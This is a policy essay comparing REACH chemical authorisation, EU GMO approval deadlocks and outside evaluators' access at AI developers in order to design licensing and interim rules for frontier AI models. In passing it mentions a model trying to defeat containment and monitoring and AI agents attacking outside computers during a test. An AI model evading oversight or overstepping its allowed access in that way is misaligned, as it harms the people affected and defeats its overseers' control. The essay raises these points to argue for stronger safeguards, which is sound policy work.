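Frontier developers have tried several arrangements with outside evaluators, all voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools much like an employee's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce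 and Goodfire, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Kierans and colleagues describe a more limited practice, in which developers contract outside evaluators to test the finished product. These evaluators may never see risks that arise during training or internal use.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What the developer controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
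| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and confidential information | Redactions, and whether access continues | Outsiders may not see the key evidence |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redactions of confidential information; it can also ask for delays | The developer helps decide what they examine |
| Evaluator hired for one model | Usually the finished product | Choice of evaluator, payment and often publication | The evaluator may want to be hired again |
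| AISI testing before release | Models that developers choose to share | Whether AISI gets the model at all | A developer can leave AISI out |

Deep access has already produced useful findings, but the public sees only part of the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and list what was missing, which is better than a silent redaction, but outsiders are still in much the same position as people who wanted to check EFSA's view of glyphosate before 2019. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version, which would meet Anthropic's concern without asking everyone to take METR's word.

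SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges those ties and shares a building with some of the companies' staff, but it has still published disagreements with Anthropic. The point about revocable access is harder to answer. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI did test the next version, but a burden of proof cannot depend on evaluators whom the developer may exclude.

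A law could make evaluators independent of developers sooner than scientists can fix the tests. It could give evaluators a right of access, assign them at random from an approved list and pay them through a levy on developers, as in Gujarat. There are few qualified evaluators, and many know the companies' staff, so random assignment would work only within a small pool at first. Evaluators would also need rules like those for laboratories, requiring them to file a plan in advance and record the exact model version and every attempt.

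With those rules, legislators could reasonably require a developer to prove a narrow claim, for example that a model gives amateurs no more than a specified amount of help with a particular task after a specified amount of elicitation. Nobody can now prove that a model would never misbehave, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban or, more likely, lead officials to accept weak evidence. To address the risk of misbehavior, legislators would do better to require particular safeguards, such as containment and monitoring, and make the developer prove that they work even if the model tries to defeat them.

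## What happens while a decision is pending

Officials need time to judge even good evidence, and the law must specify what a company may do in the meantime. Under REACH, a company that wants to keep using one of the most dangerous chemicals must prove its case, but if it applies in time, it may continue until officials decide. Their decisions have often come more than a year late, so a company can benefit from filing even an application that deserves to fail. Similar delays in reviewing frontier models could leave unsafe models in use or, if release had to wait for approval, keep safe ones off the market for just as long.

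### From the candidate list to a permit

Suppose new studies show that V, the waterproofing compound, damages fertility. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can then propose it as a substance of very high concern. V goes on the candidate list if nobody objects or if ECHA's committee of member states agrees unanimously. If the committee is divided, the Commission decides. Companies may still use V after it is listed, but they have to tell their customers about it.

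At least once every two years, ECHA recommends some of the candidates for the authorisation list, giving priority to those with the worst properties, the widest uses or the largest volumes. The Commission decides which to list and does not have to follow the recommendation. *The Need for Speed* (2022), a study for the EEB by Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, found that by June 2022 the Commission had listed 59 of the 99 entries ECHA had recommended.

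If the Commission lists V, it sets a sunset date, after which nobody may use V without permission, and an application date at least 18 months earlier. An applicant that relies on adequate control has to show that exposure stays below the level at which V could do harm, but the law rules out this ground for substances with no known safe level. Without that ground, an applicant has to rely on V's benefits and the lack of a suitable alternative. For example, a maker of firefighters' jackets might argue that no other coating survives the heat.

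Two expert committees at ECHA examine the application. One assesses the risk, and the other the economic case and the alternatives. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision, which it puts to the REACH Committee of member state representatives. The draft needs a qualified majority, and the law sets no deadline for the final decision.

A company that applied by the application date may keep using the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides. During that time, it does not have to meet any conditions a permit would impose, such as limits on quantity or extra monitoring.

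REACH allows ten months for the committees' draft opinions, about five for the applicant's comments and the final opinions, and three for the Commission's draft decision. These add up to 18 months, so if everyone kept to time, the draft would be ready at about the sunset date. Letting a factory stay open while it waits is fair when officials are a few weeks late, but it becomes a problem when they are late by a year or more.

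### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates bad administration in EU institutions but cannot force them to change. Her office asked the Commission for its record on authorisation and inspected 12 files. On average, the Commission had taken 14.5 months to produce a draft decision instead of three. Her *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, issued in October 2024, adds that the Commission had finished only 38 procedures within a year of receiving the committees' opinions. Another 151 had taken longer, up to 54 months, and 31 more were still open after more than 18 months.

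An overrun of this size can make an application profitable even if it is certain to be refused. Suppose a company earns €100,000 a month from using a listed substance, and an application costs it €300,000. If the draft decision comes 11.5 months late, the company earns €1.15 million in the extra time. The Ombudsman said nobody could rule out that companies had deliberately used applications this way, because ECHA's first check establishes whether "all the boxes have been ticked" and does not examine the quality of the information. She did not find that any had done so.

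She concluded that the delays were maladministration. She recommended that the Commission promptly reject applications with too little information, so that the applicants would have to stop using the substance.

The Commission replied that most of the causes were beyond its control. It had received a "huge influx" of applications after listing substances that many industries use, and neither it nor ECHA had the capacity to handle them. Member states were often divided, and new court rulings had forced it to reassess every pending case. It also said it could not refuse more applications, because the expert committees had supported almost all of them and the companies would sue.

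The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, which closed the inquiry in June 2025, accepts that these factors may have contributed to the delays but not that they justify them, and it maintains the finding of maladministration. The Commission's industry and environment departments draft each decision jointly and have to agree, a cause of delay that was clearly within the Commission's control. The Commission also sounds out member states before it finishes a draft, which probably adds to the delay. The delays also predate the latest court ruling, of April 2023. In early 2022, Santos and colleagues had already put the median wait between ECHA's opinion and the Commission's decision at 16 months.

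The Commission's worry about lawsuits is more understandable, since it would be refusing applications that its own experts had supported. But it also loses in court when it accepts applications too easily.

### The chromate rulings

In November 2013, the company DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red, for uses such as road markings and paint for steel bridges. Both pigments can cause cancer and damage reproduction. The Commission granted the permit in September 2016, more than 15 months after the sunset date of 21 May 2015. During the discussions, two member states and Norway had said they did not use these pigments for yellow road markings, and one of those member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. Sweden voted against the permit and then challenged it in court.

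The permit covered only cases in which no other pigment would perform as well, and DCC's customers had to explain later why they needed DCC's pigments. The EU's General Court annulled the permit in March 2019 (case T-837/16) because the Commission should have established that no suitable alternative existed before granting it. The Commission had instead made that legal test a condition of the permit and left customers to find out whether they met it.

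The Commission appealed and lost. In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), case C-389/19 P, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the applicant must show that there is no suitable alternative. If the Commission still has real doubts after examining all the evidence, it must refuse authorisation. The applicant does not need absolute certainty, and the Commission may overlook negligible doubts. But the Commission may not require a substitute to perform just as well as the original, because that would block most substitutes, which authorisation is meant to encourage.

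When Sweden got DCC's permit annulled, the company's application became pending again, so DCC could go on selling the pigments and would have escaped the permit's limits of 2,100 tonnes of yellow and 900 tonnes of red a year. The General Court had annulled the permit with immediate effect because it thought this would stop the sales, and ClientEarth's *EU tribunal deems lead chromates authorisation illegal* announced that DCC could no longer sell the pigments in the EU. The Court of Justice noticed the mistake and kept the annulled permit's conditions in force until the Commission made a new decision. The Commission later proposed to refuse the application.

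The same problem arose again with chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that metal platers use to make hard or shiny surfaces. The European Parliament challenged a permit that covered many companies, and in April 2023, in case C-144/21, the Court of Justice annulled most of it. The application did not contain enough information to judge the risk, and it described the uses too broadly to compare them with alternatives. The court kept the permit's conditions in force for one year so that the Commission had time to decide again.

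The Commission missed that date. According to its Q&A *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (May 2025), the companies have been free to use chromium trioxide since 20 April 2024 without the permit's conditions or monitoring. The Commission notes that in an earlier case the company voluntarily kept at least some of the safeguards. The Parliament won its lawsuit because the evidence of safety was too weak, but the result left workers, at least for a time, with less legal protection than they had under the permit.

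The ruling also added to the backlog. The Commission reviewed its other pending applications and found that 12 did not meet the new standard, mostly because the applicants had not justified the performance they required of a substitute. It asked them for the missing information and planned to return to the cases in late 2025. This was considerate towards companies that had applied when the Commission was less strict. But in a 2022 decision the Commission had said that accepting late information would be "an abuse of process", because a dangerous substance would stay on the market longer.

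The judges put the burden of proof where the legislators had intended. But an applicant that fails to meet that burden loses nothing until someone rules against it, and the courts could not make the Commission rule quickly.

### Restriction, and how long both procedures take

The authorities have to make the case for a restriction. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, announces that it intends to propose one and then has a year to show that the substance poses an unacceptable risk. The same two expert committees then have about a year to give their opinions. The Commission again has three months to draft a decision, and the member states vote on it. *Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026), a study for the EEB and ClientEarth, calculates that the whole procedure should take no more than 30 months.

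Authorisation and restriction place the burden of proof on opposite sides, but under both, companies may use the substance while officials decide. Authorisation still puts more pressure on companies, because any company that misses the application date has to stop using the substance at the sunset date, and an applicant knows it may be refused. Under restriction, companies don't have to stop unless officials finish the process.

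The Commission told the Ombudsman that it now prefers restrictions and is more cautious about adding substances to the authorisation list, because restrictions do not require thousands of companies to apply. A restriction on chromium trioxide and related substances is in preparation, according to SCI's *Europe unveils revised rolling list for REACH restrictions roadmap*. A well-drafted restriction could end the uncertainty for everyone at once, but it also moves the burden of proof back to the authorities.

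Santos and colleagues measured how long each stage of the two procedures had taken by early 2022 and added up the medians.

| Stage of a restriction | Months | Stage of an authorisation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From announcement to proposal | 12 | From announcement to candidate list | 6 |
| Committees' opinions | 17 | ECHA's recommendation | 24 |
| Sending the opinions to the Commission | 1 | Commission's decision to list the substance | 23 |
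| Commission's decision and publication | 19 | Application and committees' opinions | 42 |
| Until the restriction takes effect | 18 | Commission's decision on the application | 16 |
| Total | 67 (5 years 7 months) | Total | 111 (9 years 3 months) |

Adding up the median times for each stage gives only a rough guide to the typical total, because a substance that is slow at one stage may be quick at another. Some of the time is deliberate, such as the last stage of a restriction, which gives companies a chance to adapt. But Santos and colleagues treated undecided cases as if the Commission had decided them in March 2022, which makes the totals too short. Five or six years for a restriction and about nine for an authorisation seem fair estimates.

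The study's more dramatic figures are much less reliable. It gives 19 years and 3 months for a restriction and 22 years and 11 months for an authorisation, counted from the first check of a company's dossier. Each total includes 12 assumed years, five for ECHA to check the dossier and seven for a member state to examine the substance in depth. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that these two steps usually overlap and that some substances skip the second. The totals are closer to a worst case than to a normal one because they apply to a substance that goes through every step in sequence.

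### The dispute over the Restrictions Roadmap

In April 2022 the Commission published a Restrictions Roadmap, a list of substances and groups that it planned to restrict faster. Four years later, Hermann and colleagues checked the 22 entries whose restrictions had been under way or fairly certain. Work on seven had not begun, and seven more were waiting for the Commission or the member states to decide. They counted six as completed, but one of these, on chemicals in babies' nappies, ended without a restriction. For the five restrictions in force, the Commission overran its three-month deadline by 13 to 47 months, about 25 on average.

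The Commission's figures seem much better. In July 2026 it reported 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). ChemRadar's *EU Releases Latest REACH Restrictions Roadmap* (2026) reports that the final version of the roadmap, released on 31 August, lists 15.

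Both sides can be right, because they counted different things. Hermann and colleagues counted only the 22 original entries and left out restrictions that were already well advanced in 2022, such as the one on microplastics, while the Commission counted everything it had adopted. The Commission also made some progress over the summer, since ChemRadar's list includes 2,4-dinitrotoluene, a carcinogen whose restriction was still pending in April. But the Commission's total does not answer the complaint about deadlines, because a restriction adopted four years late counts the same as one adopted on time.

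Hermann and colleagues also estimate that delays to six restrictions caused 98,355 tonnes of pollution. They multiplied the yearly releases by the length of each delay. Lead from shooting and fishing makes up about 86% of the total, so the total is a poor guide to the other five restrictions. It is best read as an upper limit, because they assumed that each restriction would have ended all releases at once, although most have exemptions and transition periods. Even so, the harm from waiting for the lead restriction is probably large, since officials estimate that eating game shot with lead reduces the IQ of 66,000 children a year.

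The Commission attributes such delays partly to companies sending it new information after the expert committees have finished. Hermann and colleagues call this a deliberate tactic. They do not prove intent, but a company has a reason to hold back its best evidence if submitting it late means more months of sales.

One unfinished procedure can also hold up another. ECHA recommended bisphenol A for the authorisation list in 2019, but the Commission postponed its decision because Germany was preparing a restriction on bisphenols as a group. By April 2026 the German work had stalled too, and neither procedure had produced a control. Only narrower rules applied, such as the limit for till receipts.

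### Four rules for a pending AI review

A law that requires officials to review a frontier model could let the developer release it during the review, bar the release until the review ends, approve the release automatically if officials miss a deadline, or permit a limited release. Each rule gives someone a reason to delay the review.

| Rule during the review | Who gains from delay | How somebody could exploit it |
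|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | The developer | File weak evidence and answer questions slowly |
| Release barred | Rivals with models already on sale, and officials who fear blame | Raise endless objections or keep asking for more tests |
| Automatic approval at a deadline | The developer, if it can use up the officials' time | Send a huge file and supply the key data at the end |
| Limited release | Depends on how much the developer may do in the meantime | Stretch the definition of "limited" |

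Under the EU's AI Act, a developer may release a model before the AI Office has looked at its report. This works if officials decide quickly and can withdraw a dangerous model. If they took 14.5 months, as the Commission does to decide on chemicals, many models would be obsolete before the decision came, and their developers would have had the full benefit of a permit without getting one.

China's filing duty is closer to the second rule. Barring release protects the public best while the evidence is unclear, and it gives the developer a strong reason to file complete evidence at the start. But the developer and its customers bear the losses from every month of official delay. If a model would earn $100 million a month, a three-month overrun costs $300 million even if the model is safe. Officials may feel little urgency, since the public will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice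 that a useful product arrived late.

Until 2016, American chemicals law let a company start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency acted. Such a deadline forces officials to concentrate on the worst cases, and companies can plan around it. But with automatic approval, a product may reach the market because the authority is short of staff. An AI law could pause the countdown while officials wait for a developer's answers, though officials could then pause it repeatedly by asking minor questions. A reasonable compromise would be to allow one pause per review, and more if the developer has withheld information.

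Santos and colleagues propose the reverse for chemicals, with an application failing if the Commission misses its deadline. Delay would then no longer benefit the applicant, who would at least have a decision to challenge in court. This seems too harsh as a general rule for AI. Officials could reject a model without giving a reason, simply by doing nothing, and a government could use this against a developer it disliked.

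In a limited release, vetted customers might use the model through the developer's own servers, with monitoring, while the weights stay private. The developer earns some revenue, and officials see how people use the model. The law would have to set the number and type of customers, because a company could otherwise describe ten million subscribers as testers. The limits also need to be tight enough that the developer still wants a final decision.

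For a new model that may have a catastrophic capability, the best rule seems to be limited release with a deadline for officials to decide. If they missed it, the limits would stay in place, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision within a few weeks. This would divide the burden of delay between the two sides. For less dangerous models, automatic approval would be good enough and leave officials more time for the serious cases.

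### Models already in use

People may already depend on a model when a new law takes effect or new evidence raises doubts about it. A hospital that uses a model to sort test results cannot replace it overnight. It makes sense to follow REACH's basic approach here and let the developer continue only if it files by a set date.

The chromate cases suggest two changes. Basic conditions, such as monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents, should apply from the day the developer files its application and stay in force even if a court annuls the permit. The right to continue while the decision is pending should also have a final date, because otherwise a developer whose model is likely to fail the review has an incentive to prolong it. Officials could extend that date once, with published reasons, if the developer was not to blame for the delay.

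An emergency suspension reverses the positions of developer and regulator, because the model is off the market while officials investigate. The FRONTIER Act limits provisional orders to 45 days, so the developer would gain if the Secretary of Commerce had not finished by then. It could supply its evidence slowly to use up that time. The 45 days should therefore not run while the developer is withholding data the Secretary has requested.

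Developers change their models during a review. The right to continue should cover the version the developer filed and any security fixes to it, but a version with new abilities should go through the review for new models. Otherwise a company could keep an old application open and release a series of much more capable models under it.

None of these interim rules would work once a developer has published a model's weights, so publishing them during a review would preempt the officials' decision. Developers should therefore wait for the final decision before publishing weights, even where the law lets them offer the same model through their own servers in the meantime.

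## Who makes the final decision

Interim rules last only until someone makes a final decision, and legislators have to choose who makes it. For GMOs, the EU asks scientists to assess safety and national governments to vote on the result. The governments almost never reach the required majority. The European Commission has therefore approved many imports without their support, while most applications to grow modified crops have not led to approval. The evidence suggests that many governments objected for reasons other than safety, which the procedure gave them no lawful way to raise.

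### From dossier to deadlock

A company that wants to import genetically modified maize for food or feed applies under Regulation 1829/2003 by sending a dossier to one member state's authority, which passes it to EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. EFSA compares the maize with conventional varieties, considers comments from national authorities and publishes an opinion. The Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a standing committee of national experts. The committee needs a qualified majority to adopt or reject the draft, which since November 2014 has meant 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population.

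If neither side has enough votes, the result is "no opinion". The Commission can then take the draft to an appeal committee, where more senior national representatives vote under the same rule. If they also fail to agree, the draft returns to the Commission, as a flowchart in the European Commission's *GMOs* (2016) shows.

In practice, the Commission then has little choice but to approve the product, EUbusiness explains. The general rules say it "may" adopt its draft, but EU law does not let it leave an application undecided indefinitely when the product is banned until approved. It must also justify a refusal, which is hard once EFSA has called the product safe. The regulation mentions "other legitimate factors" besides safety, but the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reported that the Commission had never been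 able to justify an EU-wide ban on those grounds.

The recent renewal of T25, a herbicide-tolerant maize, followed this pattern. BASF applied to keep importing it in March 2024. EFSA published a favourable opinion in August 2025, and nobody commented in the public consultation. The standing committee failed to agree in December, as did the appeal committee in January 2026. The European Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw the draft, but the Commission approved it on 10 March, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). Parliament's objections are not binding. Parliament passed 74 objections to GMO approvals in its two previous terms, as the European Parliament's *Genetically modified soybean MON 87705* (2026) records, and 31 more in the current term by October 2026, according to Votemap's *Objection to the renewal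 of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*.

### The voting record

*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) collects the results of 118 votes held between December 2003 and early 2015, 61 in the standing committee and 57 at the higher level. Only one vote produced a qualified majority, and the Commission counted none over roughly the same period. Deadlock is rare elsewhere. In 2012, national experts held 1,946 votes on Commission drafts of all kinds, and only 82, or about 4%, ended without an opinion.

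Abstentions make deadlock more likely because they count towards neither majority. In February 2014, ministers considered whether farmers could grow maize 1507, which produces its own insecticide. Five countries were in favour, 19 were against, and Germany, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic abstained. The 19 opponents had about 53% of the EU's population, too little for a rejection under the current thresholds. If the abstaining countries had been left out of the total, the opponents' share would have been about 68%, which is enough.

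In 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions in the appeal committee and publish how each country voted. Its concerns went beyond GMOs, since a Commission document notes that governments had also failed to agree on the weedkiller glyphosate in 2016. The proposal stalled, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025. A government can therefore still help to block a majority by abstaining, and then blame the Commission for the approval.

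### Years for imports, decades for cultivation

EU approvals of genetically engineered crops between 1996 and 2015, almost all for import, took an average of 1,763 days, or almost five years (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2016, *Trends in Genetically Engineered Crops' Approval Times*). The scientific assessment took about two and a half years and the political stage more than a year and a half, so voting was not the main cause of delay. American approvals from 1998 onwards took even longer, 2,467 days, but that figure includes field trials, which applicants for EU import approval have usually finished before they apply.

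Some import applications still take longer than the old average. A company applied in December 2019 to import a modified soybean called DBN-09004-6, and the Commission had only drafted a decision when Parliament objected in February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision* (2026).

The EU approved only three GMOs for cultivation between 1990 and 2015, too few for an average to mean much. By 2015, 61 modified crops had permission for import. Of the three approved for cultivation, the only one still in use in 2015 was MON810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2013 it covered 1.5% of the EU's maize area, and more than 90% of that was in Spain.

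The application to grow maize 1507 dates from 2001. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on it, which led to the ministers' inconclusive vote the following year. In March 2017 the appeal committee considered the cultivation of three modified maizes and again found no majority for or against, according to Greens/EFA's *GMOs fail to secure support of Member States*.

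MON810 has benefited from the same inaction. Its maker applied to renew its permit in 2007, and the old permit stays valid until the Commission decides. Meunier (2024) reports in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* that the Commission had not decided by November 2024. The delay has therefore kept newer competitors off the market while the old product stays on sale, although nobody has shown that the old one is safer.

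### The halt in approvals

The EU stopped approving GMOs in late 1998, although no EU law had suspended approvals. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GMOs. They had enough votes to prevent a majority, and the Commission stopped advancing applications. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003.

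The EU denied that it had a moratorium. It also argued that the science was still developing and that it needed better legislation before approving more crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed between June 1999 and August 2003 and had caused "undue delay". It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. The panel reasoned that incomplete science does not excuse an authority from deciding, since the authority can refuse an application or approve it with conditions.

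The panel did not rule on whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. It treated the moratorium as a procedural delay, so the EU did not have to support it with a risk assessment. But it found that six member states had unlawfully banned crops the EU had already approved, because they had not based the bans on risk assessments even though there was enough evidence to do the assessments.

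The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a sweet maize after ministers had failed to agree. By then the EU had the labelling and tracing rules the five governments had asked for, but later votes still did not produce majorities.

### The Amflora potato

BASF developed Amflora, a potato with starch suited to making paper, and applied to Swedish authorities for approval in August 1996. EFSA eventually gave a favourable opinion, but in July 2007 ten countries voted for the potato, 11 voted against and six abstained. BASF sued the Commission in 2008 for failing to act.

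Scientists disagreed about Amflora too. The potato contained a gene for antibiotic resistance, which BASF had used to identify the cells it had successfully modified. Critics feared that bacteria might pick up the gene. The Commission consulted EFSA again, and in 2009 the agency confirmed its view, although two of its experts dissented. The Commission then revised its draft decisions and adopted them without another vote by the member states in March 2010, more than 13 years after BASF had applied.

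Farmers planted little of the Amflora potato, and several countries banned it. In January 2012 BASF stopped selling it and announced it was moving its plant science headquarters to the United States. Policy Options attributes the move partly to the long wait for Amflora and says it eliminated several hundred EU jobs.

Hungary had challenged the approval, and the General Court annulled it in December 2013. The court held that the Commission should have put its revised drafts to the national committees, because the new EFSA opinion and the two dissents might have changed some governments' votes. It did not decide whether the potato was safe. The ruling was reasonable, since governments cannot vote properly on reasons they have never seen. But it came almost two years after BASF had given up on the product, and the vote the Commission skipped would probably have ended in another deadlock.

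### Letting countries refuse

Until 2015, an EU member state that wanted to ban an approved genetically modified crop had to present scientific evidence of a serious risk. By early 2014, eight countries had bans on MON810 maize in force. The European Food Safety Authority found that none of the national bans submitted to it had a sound scientific basis, according to a briefing on EUbusiness.

Directive 2015/412 gave governments other grounds for refusing cultivation, including land use, farm policy and social or economic effects. They may not rely on health or environmental risks that EFSA has already assessed. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company, through the Commission, to exclude its territory. If the company refuses, the government can pass its own ban, which must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions had asked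 for exclusions, and the companies did not object.

CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* recounts that Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, had promised to review the approval rules. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed. Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75, partly because members doubted that a country could keep out products that, unlike crops in a field, moved freely through the single market.

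### Why governments kept objecting

In the votes that Smart and colleagues studied, a country's identity explained most of what their statistical model could explain. Adding the type of crop, the modified trait, the intended use, the applicant's home country and the year raised the model's explanatory power only from 0.44 to 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Austria voted against every application and the Netherlands supported every one. The procedure is based on the assumption that scientific caution explains the votes, but if that were the main explanation, they should have varied with the evidence on each crop.

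Support for modified maize also fell as experience with it grew. In 1998, ten of the 15 member states voted for MON810 and only one voted against. In 2014, five of 28 supported maize 1507, which is also insect-resistant. A government could still object consistently to EFSA's methods on scientific grounds. Parliament, for example, complains that EFSA doesn't require long-term toxicity studies and that its GMO panel doesn't assess herbicide residues on the plants. These complaints concern safety and would apply to many crops. But the Commission says most national objections were not scientific, and although it was a party to the dispute, the voting pattern supports its claim.

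The evidence is weak for foreign governments' long-held suspicion that the EU was protecting its own farmers and seed companies. The applicant's home country made little difference to the votes, and Amflora, a German company's product, took longer to approve than most American ones. The EU also imports most of the plant protein for its animal feed, largely from countries that grow modified soybeans. A protectionist would have more reason to block those imports than to stop European farmers from growing modified crops, yet European governments resisted cultivation more.

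Domestic interests may matter more than foreign trade. Research that Smart and colleagues cite links countries' votes to public fear of GMOs, agriculture's share of employment, the size of the organic sector and the responsible minister's political party. Purnhagen and Wesseler add that people's dislike of losses, which Sunstein also notes, gives campaigners against a technology an advantage, and that politicians seeking re-election respond to it.

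Some people think that altering an organism's genes is wrong even if it harms nobody. Applegate traces this objection to old stories about people punished for playing God, and argues that it helps explain why opposition was so strong without any known disaster. A safety assessment cannot address this objection, so before the 2015 opt-out, a government that shared it had to argue about toxicity or stray pollen instead. Governments' rapid use of the opt-out is good evidence that they wanted other grounds for objecting, but it doesn't show that their reasons were mainly ethical, because the directive also covers economic and planning concerns.

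Distrust after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, helps to explain the timing. British officials had assured the public that beef from infected cattle was safe, but in March 1996 the government admitted a probable link with a fatal human brain disease. The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe later that year. The crisis also led EU judges to extend precaution from environmental policy to food for the first time, in their rulings on British beef (Poljak, 2019, *Precautionary Principle in EU Food Safety Law*). But BSE doesn't explain the differences between countries. Britain had by far the most cases and usually voted for modified crops, while Austria, which had no confirmed case until 2001, always voted against them.

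The evidence therefore suggests that the deadlock came from a mixture of ethical, economic and political objections that governments could not lawfully raise, and that BSE made the public more receptive to them. The opt-out let governments act on those objections, but they were still deadlocked in the 2017 vote on cultivation. Some governments may oppose growing a crop anywhere in the EU, and others may see no political benefit in voting for one.

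### Who could license a frontier model

An AI licensing law could give the final decision to a technical body, a minister, a court or a vote of states. The table shows how each would handle deadlock and objections unrelated to safety, and how someone could capture it (turn it to a private or political purpose).

| Final decision-maker | What happens on deadlock | How somebody could capture it | Where other objections go |
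|---|---|---|---|
| Technical body | The chair has a casting vote, or the law says what a tie means | Developers offer its staff jobs, or the government replaces its members | To the legislature, when it writes or amends the law |
| Minister advised by experts | One person cannot tie, but can postpone the decision | Lobbying, political favours or a grudge against a developer | To the minister, who can weigh them openly |
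| Court | The judge must rule, and whoever bears the burden of proof loses if doubt remains | Better-funded lawyers and experts, or the choice of a friendly court | Usually nowhere, unless the law lists them |
| Vote of states | The case passes to another body, or a default applies | Developers lobby their home governments, and governments trade votes | Into the vote, even if the law excludes them |

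A technical body is the best judge of a narrow question, such as whether a model's safeguards stop amateurs from getting help with a biological weapon. The US Food and Drug Administration already decides whether to approve medicines this way. Regulatory capture is a bigger danger in AI because the pool of experts is small and close to the developers. The rule for a tied vote should match the burden of proof, so if the developer has to prove safety, a tie should mean no licence. EU law on GMOs also puts the burden on the applicant, but if governments deadlock after the European Food Safety Authority has given a favourable opinion, the import is usually approved.

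A minister can take responsibility for a choice that science cannot settle, and voters know whom to blame. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce this role in emergencies. The minister should have to publish the experts' advice and answer it with reasons of the same scientific quality, as EU judges required in Pfizer's antibiotics case. The minister also needs a deadline, because a minister who fears criticism from both sides may do nothing.

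Anthropic's leaked draft would let a federal court decide whether to stop a model. Judges are harder to lobby than ministers, but they depend on the two sides for technical evidence, and a developer can usually afford more experts than a new agency can. Courts seem better suited to reviewing decisions than to making them. In the Amflora and maize 1507 cases, judges could enforce the procedure and tell the Commission to act, but they could not make governments agree.

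Approval by a vote of states would give a licence broad legitimacy. But countries with leading developers would have a reason to approve their own companies' models, and countries without leading developers might vote against those models for commercial reasons. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by having the Commission enforce the rules on general-purpose models without putting each case to the member states.

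A model could pass every safety test and still be likely to replace many office workers. If the licensing law covers only catastrophic risk, a government worried about jobs has the same incentive as Austria had with modified maize. It can question the tests, ask for more studies and abstain from the vote. Developers would then spend months answering safety questions when the real concern was jobs, and officials might start to dismiss genuine warnings as political.

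National opt-outs could accommodate some of these objections. A country could keep a licensed model out of its schools, courts or police force on ethical or economic grounds, without claiming that the model was dangerous. But an opt-out would not protect it from a pandemic that someone abroad started with the model's help. Countries therefore need a common rule on catastrophic risk wherever possible, though each can make its own decisions about particular uses.

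The most workable arrangement would probably be for a technical body to decide by a fixed date whether a model is safe. A minister could then refuse an approved model within 30 days, but only in public and on grounds listed in the law. If the minister did nothing, the technical decision would stand, and either the developer or affected citizens could ask a court to review it. The minister should not be able to license a model that the body had rejected as a catastrophic risk, because that power would encourage developers to lobby for exceptions. This limit would sometimes keep a useful model off the market when the experts were too cautious, so the developer should be able to submit new evidence and get a quick second decision.

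## Release in steps, monitoring and expiry

A regulator can make several decisions over the life of a product. EU law on GMOs has separate rules for laboratory work, field trials and sale, and a permit to sell lasts no more than ten years, whereas a chemical's registration under REACH never expires. Stepwise permission would also suit frontier models, but the rules would have to start with training and testing, because AI agents have already attacked outside computers during a test. Publishing a model's weights would have to be the last step, because nobody can reverse it.

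### From the laboratory to the market

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers work with modified micro-organisms in closed facilities. The laboratory assesses each activity and puts it in one of four classes, from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4. Higher classes require stricter containment, such as airlocks and filtered air. A laboratory must notify the authority before it first uses its premises for this work. It can then start new class 1 projects without further notice, as long as it keeps its risk assessments and produces them on request. Each new activity in class 3 or 4 requires the authority's written consent. If the authority has already cleared the premises for such work, it has 45 days to decide. Otherwise, it has 90 days.

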